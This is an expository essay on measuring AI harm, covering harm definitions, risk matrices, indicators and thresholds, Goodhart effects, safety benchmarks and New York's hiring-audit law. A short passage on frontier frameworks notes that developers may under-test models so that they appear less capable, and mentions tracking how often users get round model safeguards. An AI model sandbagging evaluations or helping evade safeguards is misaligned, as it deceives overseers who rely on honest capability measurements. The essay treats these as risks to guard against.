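The two teams also disagree about how harmful the original two treatments are, although both find Treatment 1 less harmful. Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, while the other team's figures are 0 and 10 per cent. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default, because effective treatments exist, and they compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after Treatment 1, 16 would have survived with Treatment 2, assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent.

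Beckers and colleagues add that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Doing nothing would then seem preferable to Treatment 2, even though half of the patients would die instead of a fifth. Richens and colleagues can partly answer this, because they weigh harm against expected utility rather than simply minimising it. On their formula, doing nothing beats Treatment 2 only if harm aversion is above 3. But they used values of 10 and 100 in their own drug example, so the objection still has force.

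The utility function matters as much as the default. Suppose another supplier's tool would hold 2,000 sound claims for one week each instead of 400 for four weeks. If every week counts equally, the new tool is worse, with 2,000 units of harm against 1,600. But savings run out, so the city might decide that each further week is twice as bad as the one before. A four-week wait then causes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of harm, and the present tool is worse, with 6,000 units against 2,000. A survey of claimants' bank balances could inform the choice between these functions, but it could not show how to weigh an unpaid bill against a month of worry.

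Someone must also decide whose view of utility to use. Beckers and colleagues normally use the affected person's view, but they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's view when the parent refuses a child ice cream. An official who thinks claimants exaggerate how much a prompt payment matters could ask for the same exception.

Defenders can accept all this. Beckers and colleagues call it a feature of their definition that people can disagree over the default, because this shows what their dispute is about. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate overall. The two sides are disagreeing about the default, and the formula doesn't settle which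 one to use.

If the city publishes its default and utility function, a claimant can dispute its decision to treat last year's delays as normal, just as they could dispute the £1,000 threshold in the UK government's impact table. But neither team gives a general rule for choosing the default or says who should choose it.

### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Few organisations calculate counterfactuals. Most use a severity scale, often in a matrix of likelihood against severity. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer call a risk "moderate" or "critical", pair "unlikely" with "high impact", or give ranges of probability and of damage in euros. They warn that scores are easy to compare but can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially across different kinds of risk. Some harms, such as discrimination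 and violations of human rights, are hard to capture even on a rough scale.

Multiplying severity by likelihood adds another problem. A five-point severity scale is ordinal, which means that it ranks harms but doesn't measure the distances between them. Multiplication treats severity 4 as twice as bad as severity 2, although the scale only establishes that it is worse.

Suppose the city rates two risks. A claimant losing her home because of a delay gets severity 5 and likelihood 1, and a claimant paying a late fee on a bill gets severity 2 and likelihood 3. The eviction scores 5 and the fee scores 6, so the fee comes first. But the city could just as validly have labelled its five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, since the order is the same. The eviction would then score 16 and the fee would still score 6, which reverses the ranking even though the city's view of each risk hasn't changed.

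If one risk is at least as severe and at least as likely as another, and strictly higher on one of the two, it ranks higher whatever positive numbers the city uses. But when one risk is more severe and the other more likely, which is when people most want a calculation, the ranking can depend on the numbers chosen.

A defender of matrices can answer that they are a rough way to decide what to look at first, and that nobody should read 6 as "20 per cent more than 5". This defence is reasonable if staff use the score to start a discussion, but less so if a threshold decides which risks get attention.

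A better fix is to define the levels precisely. If each step up in severity means twice as much harm, and each step up in likelihood means twice the probability, staff should add the level numbers instead of multiplying them. The eviction then scores 6 and the fee 5. But someone has to defend the claim that each step doubles the harm, and that claim is a judgement about how much worse it is to lose a home than to pay a fee.

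Thresholds have a similar effect, even where the data are excellent. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names signalled different races and genders. For one model, they compared how often white men and Black men reached the top 50. A common rule of thumb treats a selection as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the other's. By that rule, discrimination occurred in 55 per cent of cases. With a threshold of two-thirds, which they derived from a statistical significance test, it occurred in 21 per cent.

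The choice of threshold moved the result by about 35 percentage points, while sampling error was only about one point either way. Wilson and colleagues class the uncertainty about the threshold as a lack of knowledge, which further research may reduce. Research might show how much a given disparity damages people's careers, but it could not by itself show how large a disparity an employer may impose. The significance test doesn't answer that question either, because it shows only whether a gap is too large to put down to chance, and a smaller gap passes when the sample is bigger.

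They also reviewed 21 metrics that researchers use to assess fairness in hiring software. Twenty measured how severe the unfairness was but not how likely it was. In 21 of 28 sets of published results, researchers reported single figures without any measure of variability. Critics of measurement often complain that numbers look too certain, and better statistics would fix much of that problem here.

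### Questionnaires and scorecards

Canada's federal departments assess their automated decision systems with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its effects and the precautions taken. The answers carry points, and the total sets an impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must apply. Departments with similar systems should therefore face similar duties, and an outsider can check the answers.

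The points still depend on judgements about harm. If an irreversible effect scores three more points than a reversible one, someone has decided how much irreversibility matters compared with everything else on the form. Because the points are added together, several minor concerns can outweigh one grave concern. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, a report from California Polytechnic State University, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) argue that such assessments are somewhat arbitrary in which impacts they include and how they weight them, because they are not based on a moral theory. They also complain that one general questionnaire has to serve very different fields and mixes practical concerns with moral ones.

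Jenkins and Nericcio's alternative is a "Human Impact Scorecard". It draws on the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people's lives go by what they are actually able to do and be. Jenkins and Nericcio list 12 capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's material conditions. An assessor identifies the goals of the field where the system will operate, selects the capabilities that fit those goals, and then finds an established measure for each capability.

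In one hypothetical case, a security agency chooses between two facial recognition products. Product A saves 2.1 quality-adjusted life years, a health measure that combines length and quality of life, while Product B saves 1.7. But people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10 for A and 3 out of 10 for B. The scorecard lists these figures separately, so a manager can see that A offers slightly more safety but causes much more discomfort about privacy, a tradeoff that a single total would hide.

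A scorecard for the benefits office might list missed rent under material conditions and skipped medicine under bodily health. It might list being treated as a suspect under affiliation, a category that includes being treated with dignity. This last entry might have to be described in words instead of numbers, which the method allows. The scorecard would be harder to put into a spreadsheet than a score of 15, but much more informative about what the tool does to people.

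The assessor makes value judgements when selecting capabilities. Jenkins and Nericcio would identify a field's goals mainly by talking to its practitioners, though they also suggest asking what users and society expect. Staff at the benefits office might say the goal is accurate payment, while claimants might say it is having enough to live on, and each answer would lead to a different scorecard. Jenkins and Nericcio also state that "the analysis is not the decision" and leave combining the figures to other decision methods.

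### Ranking without numbers

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid arbitrary numbers by using only rankings. The researchers took 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, the public repository whose volunteers wrote one of the harm taxonomies. Each annotation recorded a type of harm and who suffered it. They ranked nine groups of people and organisations by how severe harm to each would be. A type of harm scores near 1 if it falls mainly on groups at the top of the ranking, and near 0 if mainly on those at the bottom.

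Political and economic harm was highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm was lowest at 0.51. The ranking used for these results put artists and content creators at 1, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. Vei and colleagues stress that this order is only an illustration and that users can supply their own.

They tested how much the order of the groups matters. After up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups, the ranking of the types of harm barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Under the most extreme orders, however, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, while the score for financial and business harm, which was spread more evenly across the groups, ranged only from 0.35 to 0.67. The method is therefore robust for people who already roughly agree about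 whose harm is most serious, but it offers little help to those who disagree, such as an official who puts government near the top and a claimant who puts vulnerable groups there.

The method also still relies partly on numbers. It spaces the nine ranks evenly, so the score is a rescaled average rank. A type of harm that always falls on the fifth group scores 0.5, and so does one that falls half on the first group and half on the ninth. The two are equally severe only if the steps between groups are equal, which Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming. Their ranking also covers who is harmed but not how much, so a one-day delay and a four-week delay to the same vulnerable claimant would count the same.

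### When people disagree about severity

All these methods rely on people to judge how bad something is, and people often disagree. Vei and colleagues cite research on the AI Incident Database, another public collection, whose curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, largely because information was incomplete. Some of this disagreement is noise that better reports and clearer instructions should reduce, and averaging several ratings is a sensible remedy for it.

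They also cite a study in which paid annotators disagreed over whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive. More information might not have helped, because the annotators could already see the whole tweet. Some may have been careless. Others may have had different values, and so drawn the line between insult and hatred in different places, or may have known from experience how a phrase affects the people it targets. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the disagreement alone, or from a statistic that measures only how much raters agree.

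How bad an outcome seems also depends on what people expect. In an experiment by Rigoli and colleagues, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, people offered the same gambles chose differently depending on whether rewards in that setting were generally high or low, even though the experimenters had told them that the setting did not affect the odds. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people compare an outcome with a default that shifts with the context, while Rigoli and colleagues attribute the result to a change in the utility function itself. Under either explanation, a person can judge the same loss differently without being careless or holding different moral principles.

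Experience also changes how seriously people take a small probability. Research that Beckers and colleagues review found that people tend to underweight rare dangers when they judge from their own uneventful past, as most drivers do, and may overweight them after reading a description or suffering a recent shock. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose as a result. Beckers and colleagues propose adjusting probabilities in the harm calculation to reflect these attitudes, but they recognise that describing how people weigh risks does not show how a government should weigh them. September 11 is a good reason for caution, because a calculation adjusted to match the public's fear would have favoured driving, which was more dangerous than flying.

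The city could investigate why its raters disagree. Suppose clerks rate a four-week delay at 2 and claimants rate it at 4. The city could ask the same people again a month later, since ratings that change at random suggest noise. It could then give both groups the same facts about missed rent and overdraft charges. If the clerks move to 4, they had lacked the claimants' experience. If both groups accept the facts and still disagree, for example because the clerks think a household should keep a month's savings, they probably differ in values. Recording the average of 3 would be reasonable if the ratings were noisy, but if the groups differ in values, neither would believe that score.

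## Controls and indicators, and when they miss the harm

After rating a late payment, the benefits office has to decide what to do about it and how to tell whether that worked. In most frameworks, staff match the harm with a control, match the control with an indicator, and choose the indicator value at which somebody must act.

### From a harm to a trigger

In one row of the city's risk register, the harm is that people with sound claims get their money late. The control is that a clerk checks every flagged claim within a week, and the indicator is the share of flagged claims that clerks check in that time. The trigger is a rule that if this share stays below 90 per cent for two months, the city must stop holding payments until clerks have cleared the backlog.

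Organisations usually track several kinds of indicator. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well an organisation meets its goals, such as the money the city saves by catching errors. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, such as the share of sound claims that the tool flags. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the controls work, such as the share of flags that clerks check within a week. The city could save a record amount in a month when it delays more people than before, so it can learn little about harm from KPIs alone.

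ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to set and monitor objectives for managing AI, and to make them measurable where practicable, which leaves room for goals that nobody can quantify. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* advises companies to set thresholds that can trigger deeper checks, but it lets them track a system "qualitatively or quantitatively" and suggests asking affected communities whether things have got better or worse. Official texts therefore put less pressure on organisations to use numbers than critics sometimes suggest. Much of the pressure comes from managers and auditors, who find numbers easier to check.

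A much stricter version of the chain comes from Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal for companies that build the most capable AI systems. It works like this:

1. The developer sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. Ideally this combines a probability with a severity over a period of time.
2. Experts write out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to real damage, and estimate the probability of each step.
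3. From these estimates the developer derives pairs of thresholds. If a KRI reaches a certain value, then a KCI must reach a certain value too.
4. The developer monitors both, during training and after release. If it can't meet the required KCI, it stops development until it can.

Their example, which they label fictional, concerns hacking. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the developer must protect the model at level 3 of a published security scale. This protection is supposed to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. Other KCIs might count how often users get round a model's safeguards each month.

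Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. Suppose the city will tolerate 1,200 person-weeks of wrongful delay a year at the benefits office, where a person-week is one person waiting for one week. If the tool wrongly flags 400 people, clerks must clear those flags within three weeks on average to stay within the limit. If it wrongly flags 300, they have four weeks.

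The city can calculate total delay because it equals the number of people multiplied by the average wait. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for converting a hacking test result into economic damage. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish and propose structured surveys of experts to estimate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless uses their pairs to judge companies' safety documents.

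### What indicators make possible

A good KRI changes before the harm occurs. If the tool starts flagging sound claims more often in March, the city can add clerks in April, before anyone falls behind on May's rent. Developers of large models can look further ahead, because a model's performance tends to improve predictably with the computing power used to train it. Campos and colleagues want them to forecast which thresholds the next model will cross and to prepare the controls before training starts. They add that developers who do this work early do it before a release date gives them a reason to cut corners.

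Thresholds written down in advance also make it harder to loosen a standard after the results are in. A manager who agreed in January that 400 wrong flags would be too many can't easily decide in December that 400 was acceptable. If the register records who owns each risk, which indicator goes with which control, and how much risk should remain, an outside auditor can check each claim, whereas a policy that only promises to "minimise delays" would leave the auditor little to check.

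Some harms can be found only by counting. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 8 per cent of valid claims from foreign nationals and 3 per cent of those from citizens. Claimants can't work out the difference from the letters they receive about their own claims. A public meeting might not reveal it either, since people from both groups would tell similar stories. Someone has to compare the rates, as Amsterdam did when it tested its own welfare-screening model.

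Indicators can also correct for biased judgement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, starts from psychological research showing that people tend to underestimate risks and cling to the first estimate they hear. Project teams have a further reason to underrate risks, because a high rating can delay a launch or cost money. Murphy and Matthews therefore divide likelihood and impact into 64 factors that staff can observe or document. A team has to answer whether anyone has tested a tool for bias, whether the application is new, and how often similar incidents have happened, instead of guessing how likely the tool is to treat groups unfairly.

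As a rule of thumb, the rating starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each relevant factor. A leak of personal data from a system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data would thus get at least 4 out of 5 for impact. The team can then combine its ratings in a formula:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The questions improve on a bare guess because a reviewer can ask to see the bias test, and an optimistic manager then has to produce it or admit that there isn't one. The formula is less convincing. With a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, controls rated 4 reduce the score from 20 to 4, and controls rated 5 reduce it to zero, which implies that no risk remains. Even controls with the lowest rating, 1, reduce the score by a fifth. The result therefore depends heavily on how good staff think their own controls are, and optimism distorts that kind of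 judgement.

Murphy and Matthews say nobody has yet shown that their framework reduces incidents or improves decisions. They also don't promise to remove subjective judgement, and consider doing so neither possible nor desirable. As with Canada's questionnaire, somebody had to choose the factors and decide how many points each is worth.

### Fewer wrong flags, longer waits

Suppose the city adopts the false-flag rate as its main indicator and tells the benefits office to lower it. The office moves its most experienced clerks to a new desk to review each flag before anyone holds the payment. They throw out 100 wrong flags a year, but the other clerks now take twice as long to check the remaining flags.

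| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims held | 400 | 300 |
| False-flag rate | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Wait for each | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total delay | 1,600 person-weeks | 2,400 person-weeks |

The indicator has improved by a quarter even though total delay has risen by half, and nobody cheated or miscalculated. A hundred people now get their money on time, but 300 wait an extra month.

A better indicator, such as total delay, would expose the problem in this case, and so would the pairs that Campos and colleagues recommend. With 300 wrong flags and a tolerance of 1,200 person-weeks, the average hold must not exceed four weeks. It lasts eight, so the control has failed and the city must stop. Someone who favours measurement could fairly say that the city's mistake was to measure too little.

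Total delay can also miss an increase in harm. Suppose the office cuts wrong flags again, to 200, and still takes eight weeks over each. Total delay returns to its original 1,600 person-weeks. But if each further week is again twice as bad as the one before, an eight-week wait causes 255 units of harm, compared with 15 for a four-week wait. Harm has therefore risen from the original 6,000 units to 51,000, although total delay is the same.

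The city could track how many people wait longer than a month. That would catch this problem but would not distinguish claimants with savings from those without, so the city might also count households with less than £500 in savings. It would still miss claimants who gave up and withdrew sound claims, since their waits end early and make the figures look better. None of these measures of delay would detect the harm to the woman who was flagged by the tool because of her nationality but paid on time.

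Each of these gaps has a remedy, usually another measurement. But an indicator can't show what the people who chose it left out. The city learns about the omission from a claimant who complains, a clerk who notices the same surnames recurring in the pile, or a food bank that sees more people in the eighth week. Once someone points out the problem, staff can often count the cases.

### When the indicator becomes a target

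The trouble gets worse when people's pay, budgets or legal position depend on the number. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed much the same of indicators used in public decisions.

In the benefits office, a bonus for checking 95 per cent of flags within a week would encourage gaming. A clerk could open every file on the sixth day, ask the claimant for another document, and record the flag as checked. The KCI would be nearly perfect, but the claimants would still be waiting. The clerk might do this honestly, believing that asking for another document was the careful thing to do.

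Evidence from older fields suggests that the worry is justified. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, reviews air pollution research that found regulated firms and their outside auditors had reported false data. Other researchers found systematic bias in the readings from official air monitors where local politicians had a say in their placement. Air pollution is among the most measurable harms, but good instruments did not stop people who wanted a particular result from distorting the measurements.

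The city can make gaming harder by pairing indicators that pull in opposite directions, such as the speed of checks and the share of decisions that claimants overturn on appeal. It can also pick files at random and telephone the people in them. AI developers may be tempted to test a model half-heartedly, so that it appears less capable and stays under the threshold. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests that try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a determined attacker would, and enough access for independent testers to run their own. These safeguards cost money, and a city that bought the tool to save money may be reluctant to pay for them.

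### What researchers have chosen to measure

Two large reviews show which indicators researchers have built and how far these are from measuring the harms people suffer. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic articles, nearly all published between 2017 and August 2023. Each measure was meant to show whether an AI system meets an ethical principle. The team recorded that principle, the part of the system the measure examined and the harm it might signal.

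About 90 per cent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Fairness alone accounted for 367, while seven other principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, shared 79. More than half of the measures applied to the model itself, over two-fifths to its outputs and a quarter to how users interact with those outputs, with some measures falling into more than one group. Few covered how the parts of a system affect one another. Many were indicators without the next link in the chain, a trigger, because they came without guidance on what value should prompt a change.

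The counts cover measures that academics in computing have proposed, not the ones companies or governments use. A principle with many measures isn't necessarily well measured, since fairness has so many partly because researchers disagree about what it means. Still, a city would find far fewer measures to borrow for checking whether claimants felt they were treated as suspects than for comparing error rates.

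Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy in the collection examined the interaction between the user and the output. In such a city's benefits office, the user is the clerk, so a survey of how respectfully the software treats its users could give excellent results without including any claimants.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI models. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only for dangers that the designers had defined beforehand, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a danger that researchers already expect. Only two were designed in a way that could reveal a wholly unforeseen danger. A model can therefore do very well on most benchmarks while having a fault that nobody thought to test for.

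Of the 210 benchmarks, 79 per cent rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the boundaries between severity levels. A typical measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. It is a proxy for safety, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm people experience.

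Failure rates are a closer proxy for real-world harm when they are weighted by how common each kind of request is. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests concerning self-harm and 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content, so it failed about twice as often on the second kind. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, requests for hateful content also appear to be nearly three times as common. Together, these figures give about 11 failures on self-harm and 69 on hateful content per million requests of all kinds, a ratio of about six to one.

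That is a better estimate of how often the model will fail in use than a developer could get from refusal rates alone. It isn't yet an estimate of harm, because one answer that helps a desperate person to hurt themselves may be worse than six hateful paragraphs. Yu and colleagues want to improve measurement rather than abandon it. Among other things, they want designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out, as only about a third do now.

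Some frameworks go further and reserve the closest tracking for risks that can be measured. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the gravest risks from its models, is one example. The April 2025 version listed five criteria that a risk had to meet before OpenAI would track it most closely. One was that tests could measure model abilities that correlate closely with the potential for severe harm.

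The criterion makes sense because a threshold can't trigger anything if no test can show that a model has crossed it, and a company that pretended otherwise would be offering false comfort. But how bad a danger would be doesn't depend on how easy it is to test for. Under this criterion, a grave risk that is hard to test for would get less protection than a similar one with a good benchmark. OpenAI partly dealt with this by keeping a second list of risks that did not yet meet all the criteria and needed more research. Whether that is enough depends on what the company does about those risks during that research.

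### Hiring audits in New York

New York City has tried to control a harm largely by making employers publish an indicator. Under its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main result is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

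Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it would allow an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city's theory was that publishing the ratios would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose better ones.

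For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched for the audits and applicant notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers judge that for themselves. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one.

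Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but the researchers doubted that the tools were really that fair. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. It is plausible that these clients were withholding bad results, because the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a bad ratio could have been used as evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

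This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results on a large scale. The students looked only a few months after the law took effect, and they mainly sampled employers that hire Cornell graduates. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law. But an average of the published ratios would cover only employers willing to publish, and nobody knows how they differ from the rest.

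The indicator is also narrow. Audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, although the first American settlement over discrimination by hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. This removed a fifth of the ratios from the published reports, most of them for indigenous groups that were already marginalised. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether an audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

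Even a complete and honestly reported impact ratio can miss unequal treatment. It compares how often each group is selected, so it can't show that a tool scores women five points lower if both men and women still pass. If the employer raises the passing score next year, some women will lose out on the job because of those five points. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on made-up profiles with names that signal different groups, therefore reports the ratio with two other measures. One shows whether changing only the name changes the decision, and the other shows gaps in scores when the decisions look equal. The name test comes close to detecting a wrong even when no harm follows.

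In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that it had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17.

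The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, as the comptroller's office pointed out in a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). People can't complain about an audit they don't know they are owed, so receiving only two complaints doesn't show that almost everything was fine. Complaints were therefore fewest in the very situation the law was meant to prevent. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

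The comptroller's auditors found all this partly by counting. They re-examined the same companies and got a different number, which critics of measurement should take into account. New York lacked a list of who uses the tools, a threshold for the ratio that would oblige someone to act, and an enforcement office that actively looked for problems.

### When every part improves

Organisations tend to give each team indicators for its own part of the system. The supplier of the city's tool reports the model's error rate. The IT department adds an identity check and reports how many impostors it stops. The payments team adds a second signature and reports fewer mistaken transfers. All three can meet their targets in the same quarter while a claimant with a valid claim waits longer than before, because she must now pass three checks instead of one.

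Engineers who study accidents treat safety as a product of how people, machines and procedures work together, so reducing the hazard in each part doesn't necessarily reduce the harm. Rismani and colleagues adopt this view and cite a sensible approach, in which an organisation measures the whole system to find out whether it hurts people and measures the parts to find out why.

For the city, that would mean starting from the people who were paid late and working backwards. It might then find remedies that it would miss by looking only at indicators of the model's quality. The city could pay flagged claims on time and recover the money later if a claim proved false. That would end the four-week wait without changing the software, though the city would never recover some of the payments. The model's supplier couldn't make that choice, and probably wouldn't think of it, since its contract covers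 the error rate. It still makes sense to hold the supplier to the error rate, because somebody has to be responsible for each part.

A trigger also needs someone with the power to act on it. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that this power tends to weaken when companies race one another. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, journalism and academic work. All four had published principles and set up bodies to review ethics or safety. Frimpong concludes that in each company these bodies had less influence over decisions than their visibility suggested, because they could only advise, had too little time before a launch, or shared responsibility with so many other departments that nobody could settle a dispute. The examples include Google's dismissal of two prominent ethics researchers and the departure of safety researchers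 from OpenAI.

The study describes a plausible mechanism but can't show how common it is. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had already had public controversies of this kind, so the sample was unlikely to include a firm whose reviewers had resisted pressure without a public dispute. One person did all the coding, without interviews or internal records, and the evidence of conflict was thinner at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI.

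The usual indicators of ethical oversight appear to be poor proxies for it. A company can count its published principles, trained staff and completed reviews, and all three can rise while reviewers lose every important argument. The number of launches that reviewers delayed or changed would be more informative, but it would also need interpreting. A count of zero could mean that reviewers had no power or that no launch needed intervention, and someone would have to read the files to find out which.

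## Adding harms together and weighing them against rights

A rating for each harm is not enough for the city to decide which supplier's tool to buy, or whether to spend its next £50,000 on clerks or on software. Managers usually want a total for such decisions. Ziosi and colleagues say that one standard use of risk management is to rank risk-reduction efforts, which helps an organisation decide where to put its resources. Harms are easiest to rank when they are all on one scale.

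The city's current tool delays benefits for 400 people by 4 weeks each. Suppose a rival tool would delay them for 40 people by 40 weeks each. Both total 1,600 person-weeks, so a manager who looked only at totals would probably buy the cheaper tool. But most people would think the rival tool worse, because 40 weeks without benefits is long enough for someone to lose their home.

The city has to make two assumptions to call the two tools equally harmful. It assumes that every week of waiting is equally bad, whoever is waiting and however long they have already waited, which gives it a common scale. It also combines harms to different people by adding up the weeks, which assumes that it doesn't matter how the weeks are distributed among claimants.

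A different scale deals with part of the problem. If each further week is twice as bad as the one before, a four-week wait causes 15 units of harm. But a forty-week wait then causes about 1.1 trillion units, more than the harm from 70 billion four-week waits. That is absurd, so even if the rule seems sensible for short waits, the city would need another for long ones. If it settles on 150 units for forty weeks, both tools cause 6,000 units of harm and are equal again. Anyone who still thinks it is worse to concentrate the harm on 40 people is objecting to adding up harm across people.

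### When adding up expected harm goes wrong

The usual way to total uncertain harms is to multiply each one by its probability and add up the results for everyone. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that this can give unreasonable answers. The method assumes that a harm of 1 counts the same for every person, and even people who accept that may care who the victims are. In one example, two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most of us would feel differently about a policy whose victims all came from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, than about one that harmed people more or less at random.

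Probabilities cause a similar difficulty. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. The expected number of people harmed is one in both cases, yet psychologists have found that people are especially troubled by singling out a victim.

Beckers and colleagues look for alternatives in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. One is probability weighting, which adjusts for how seriously people take a risk. Hoda Heidari and colleagues, whose work they discuss, use a curve that inflates small chances. But if people treat one in a thousand as if it were one in a hundred, a risk shared by a thousand people scores 10 while a certain victim still scores 1, so singling someone out counts as less harmful. If people ignore such a small chance, the shared risk scores 0. How people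 perceive small risks seems a poor basis for deciding whether a policy may pick out a victim.

Weighting is better at explaining why people's rankings look inconsistent. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that most people would rank one premature death as worse than five million moderate headaches, and the headaches as worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. They would also rank that risk as worse than the single death, so their rankings form a circle. Beckers and colleagues reply that Norcross describes the risk in two ways, and that people ignore it when it comes from driving out to buy headache tablets but exaggerate it when it comes from poisonous gas. That may mean people's rankings aren't inconsistent, but the expected number of deaths is five in both cases.

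Other rules don't require a single agreed set of probabilities. Suppose the city must choose between holding flagged payments and paying everyone on time, which would mean cutting a hardship fund to cover the losses. It doesn't know how many claimants have savings.

| Units of harm | Most have savings | Few have savings |
|---|---|---|
| Hold flagged payments | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Pay on time, cut the fund | 5,000 | 6,000 |

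- Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The city would pay on time, because 6,000 is lower than 7,000.
- Minimax regret looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice would have been. Paying on time could cause 4,000 units more than necessary and holding payments only 1,000, so the city would hold them.
- If experts put the chance that few claimants have savings anywhere between 50 and 90 per cent, the city could compare the worst expected result for each option. That is 6,400 units for holding and 5,900 for paying, so it would pay on time.

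With a single agreed probability, minimising expected harm would favour paying on time only if that probability were above 80 per cent. The table stays the same however cautious a public office is with other people's rent money, so someone has to decide how cautious it should be.

### Putting a price on unfairness

To deal with unfairness between groups, Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The analyst adds up everyone's harm as usual, then adds a penalty to the total if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount.

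In the earlier case, the tool wrongly flags 8 per cent of sound claims from foreign nationals and 3 per cent of those from citizens. Each wrong flag means a four-week wait, so foreign nationals with sound claims lose 0.32 weeks each on average, compared with about 0.16 weeks for all claimants with sound claims. The penalty applies to this gap of about 0.16 weeks if the city's limit is 0.1 weeks, but not if it is 0.2. A penalty of 1,000 person-weeks raises the tool's total from 1,600 to 2,600. It means the city would accept up to 1,000 more person-weeks of delay to avoid treating foreign nationals this much worse.

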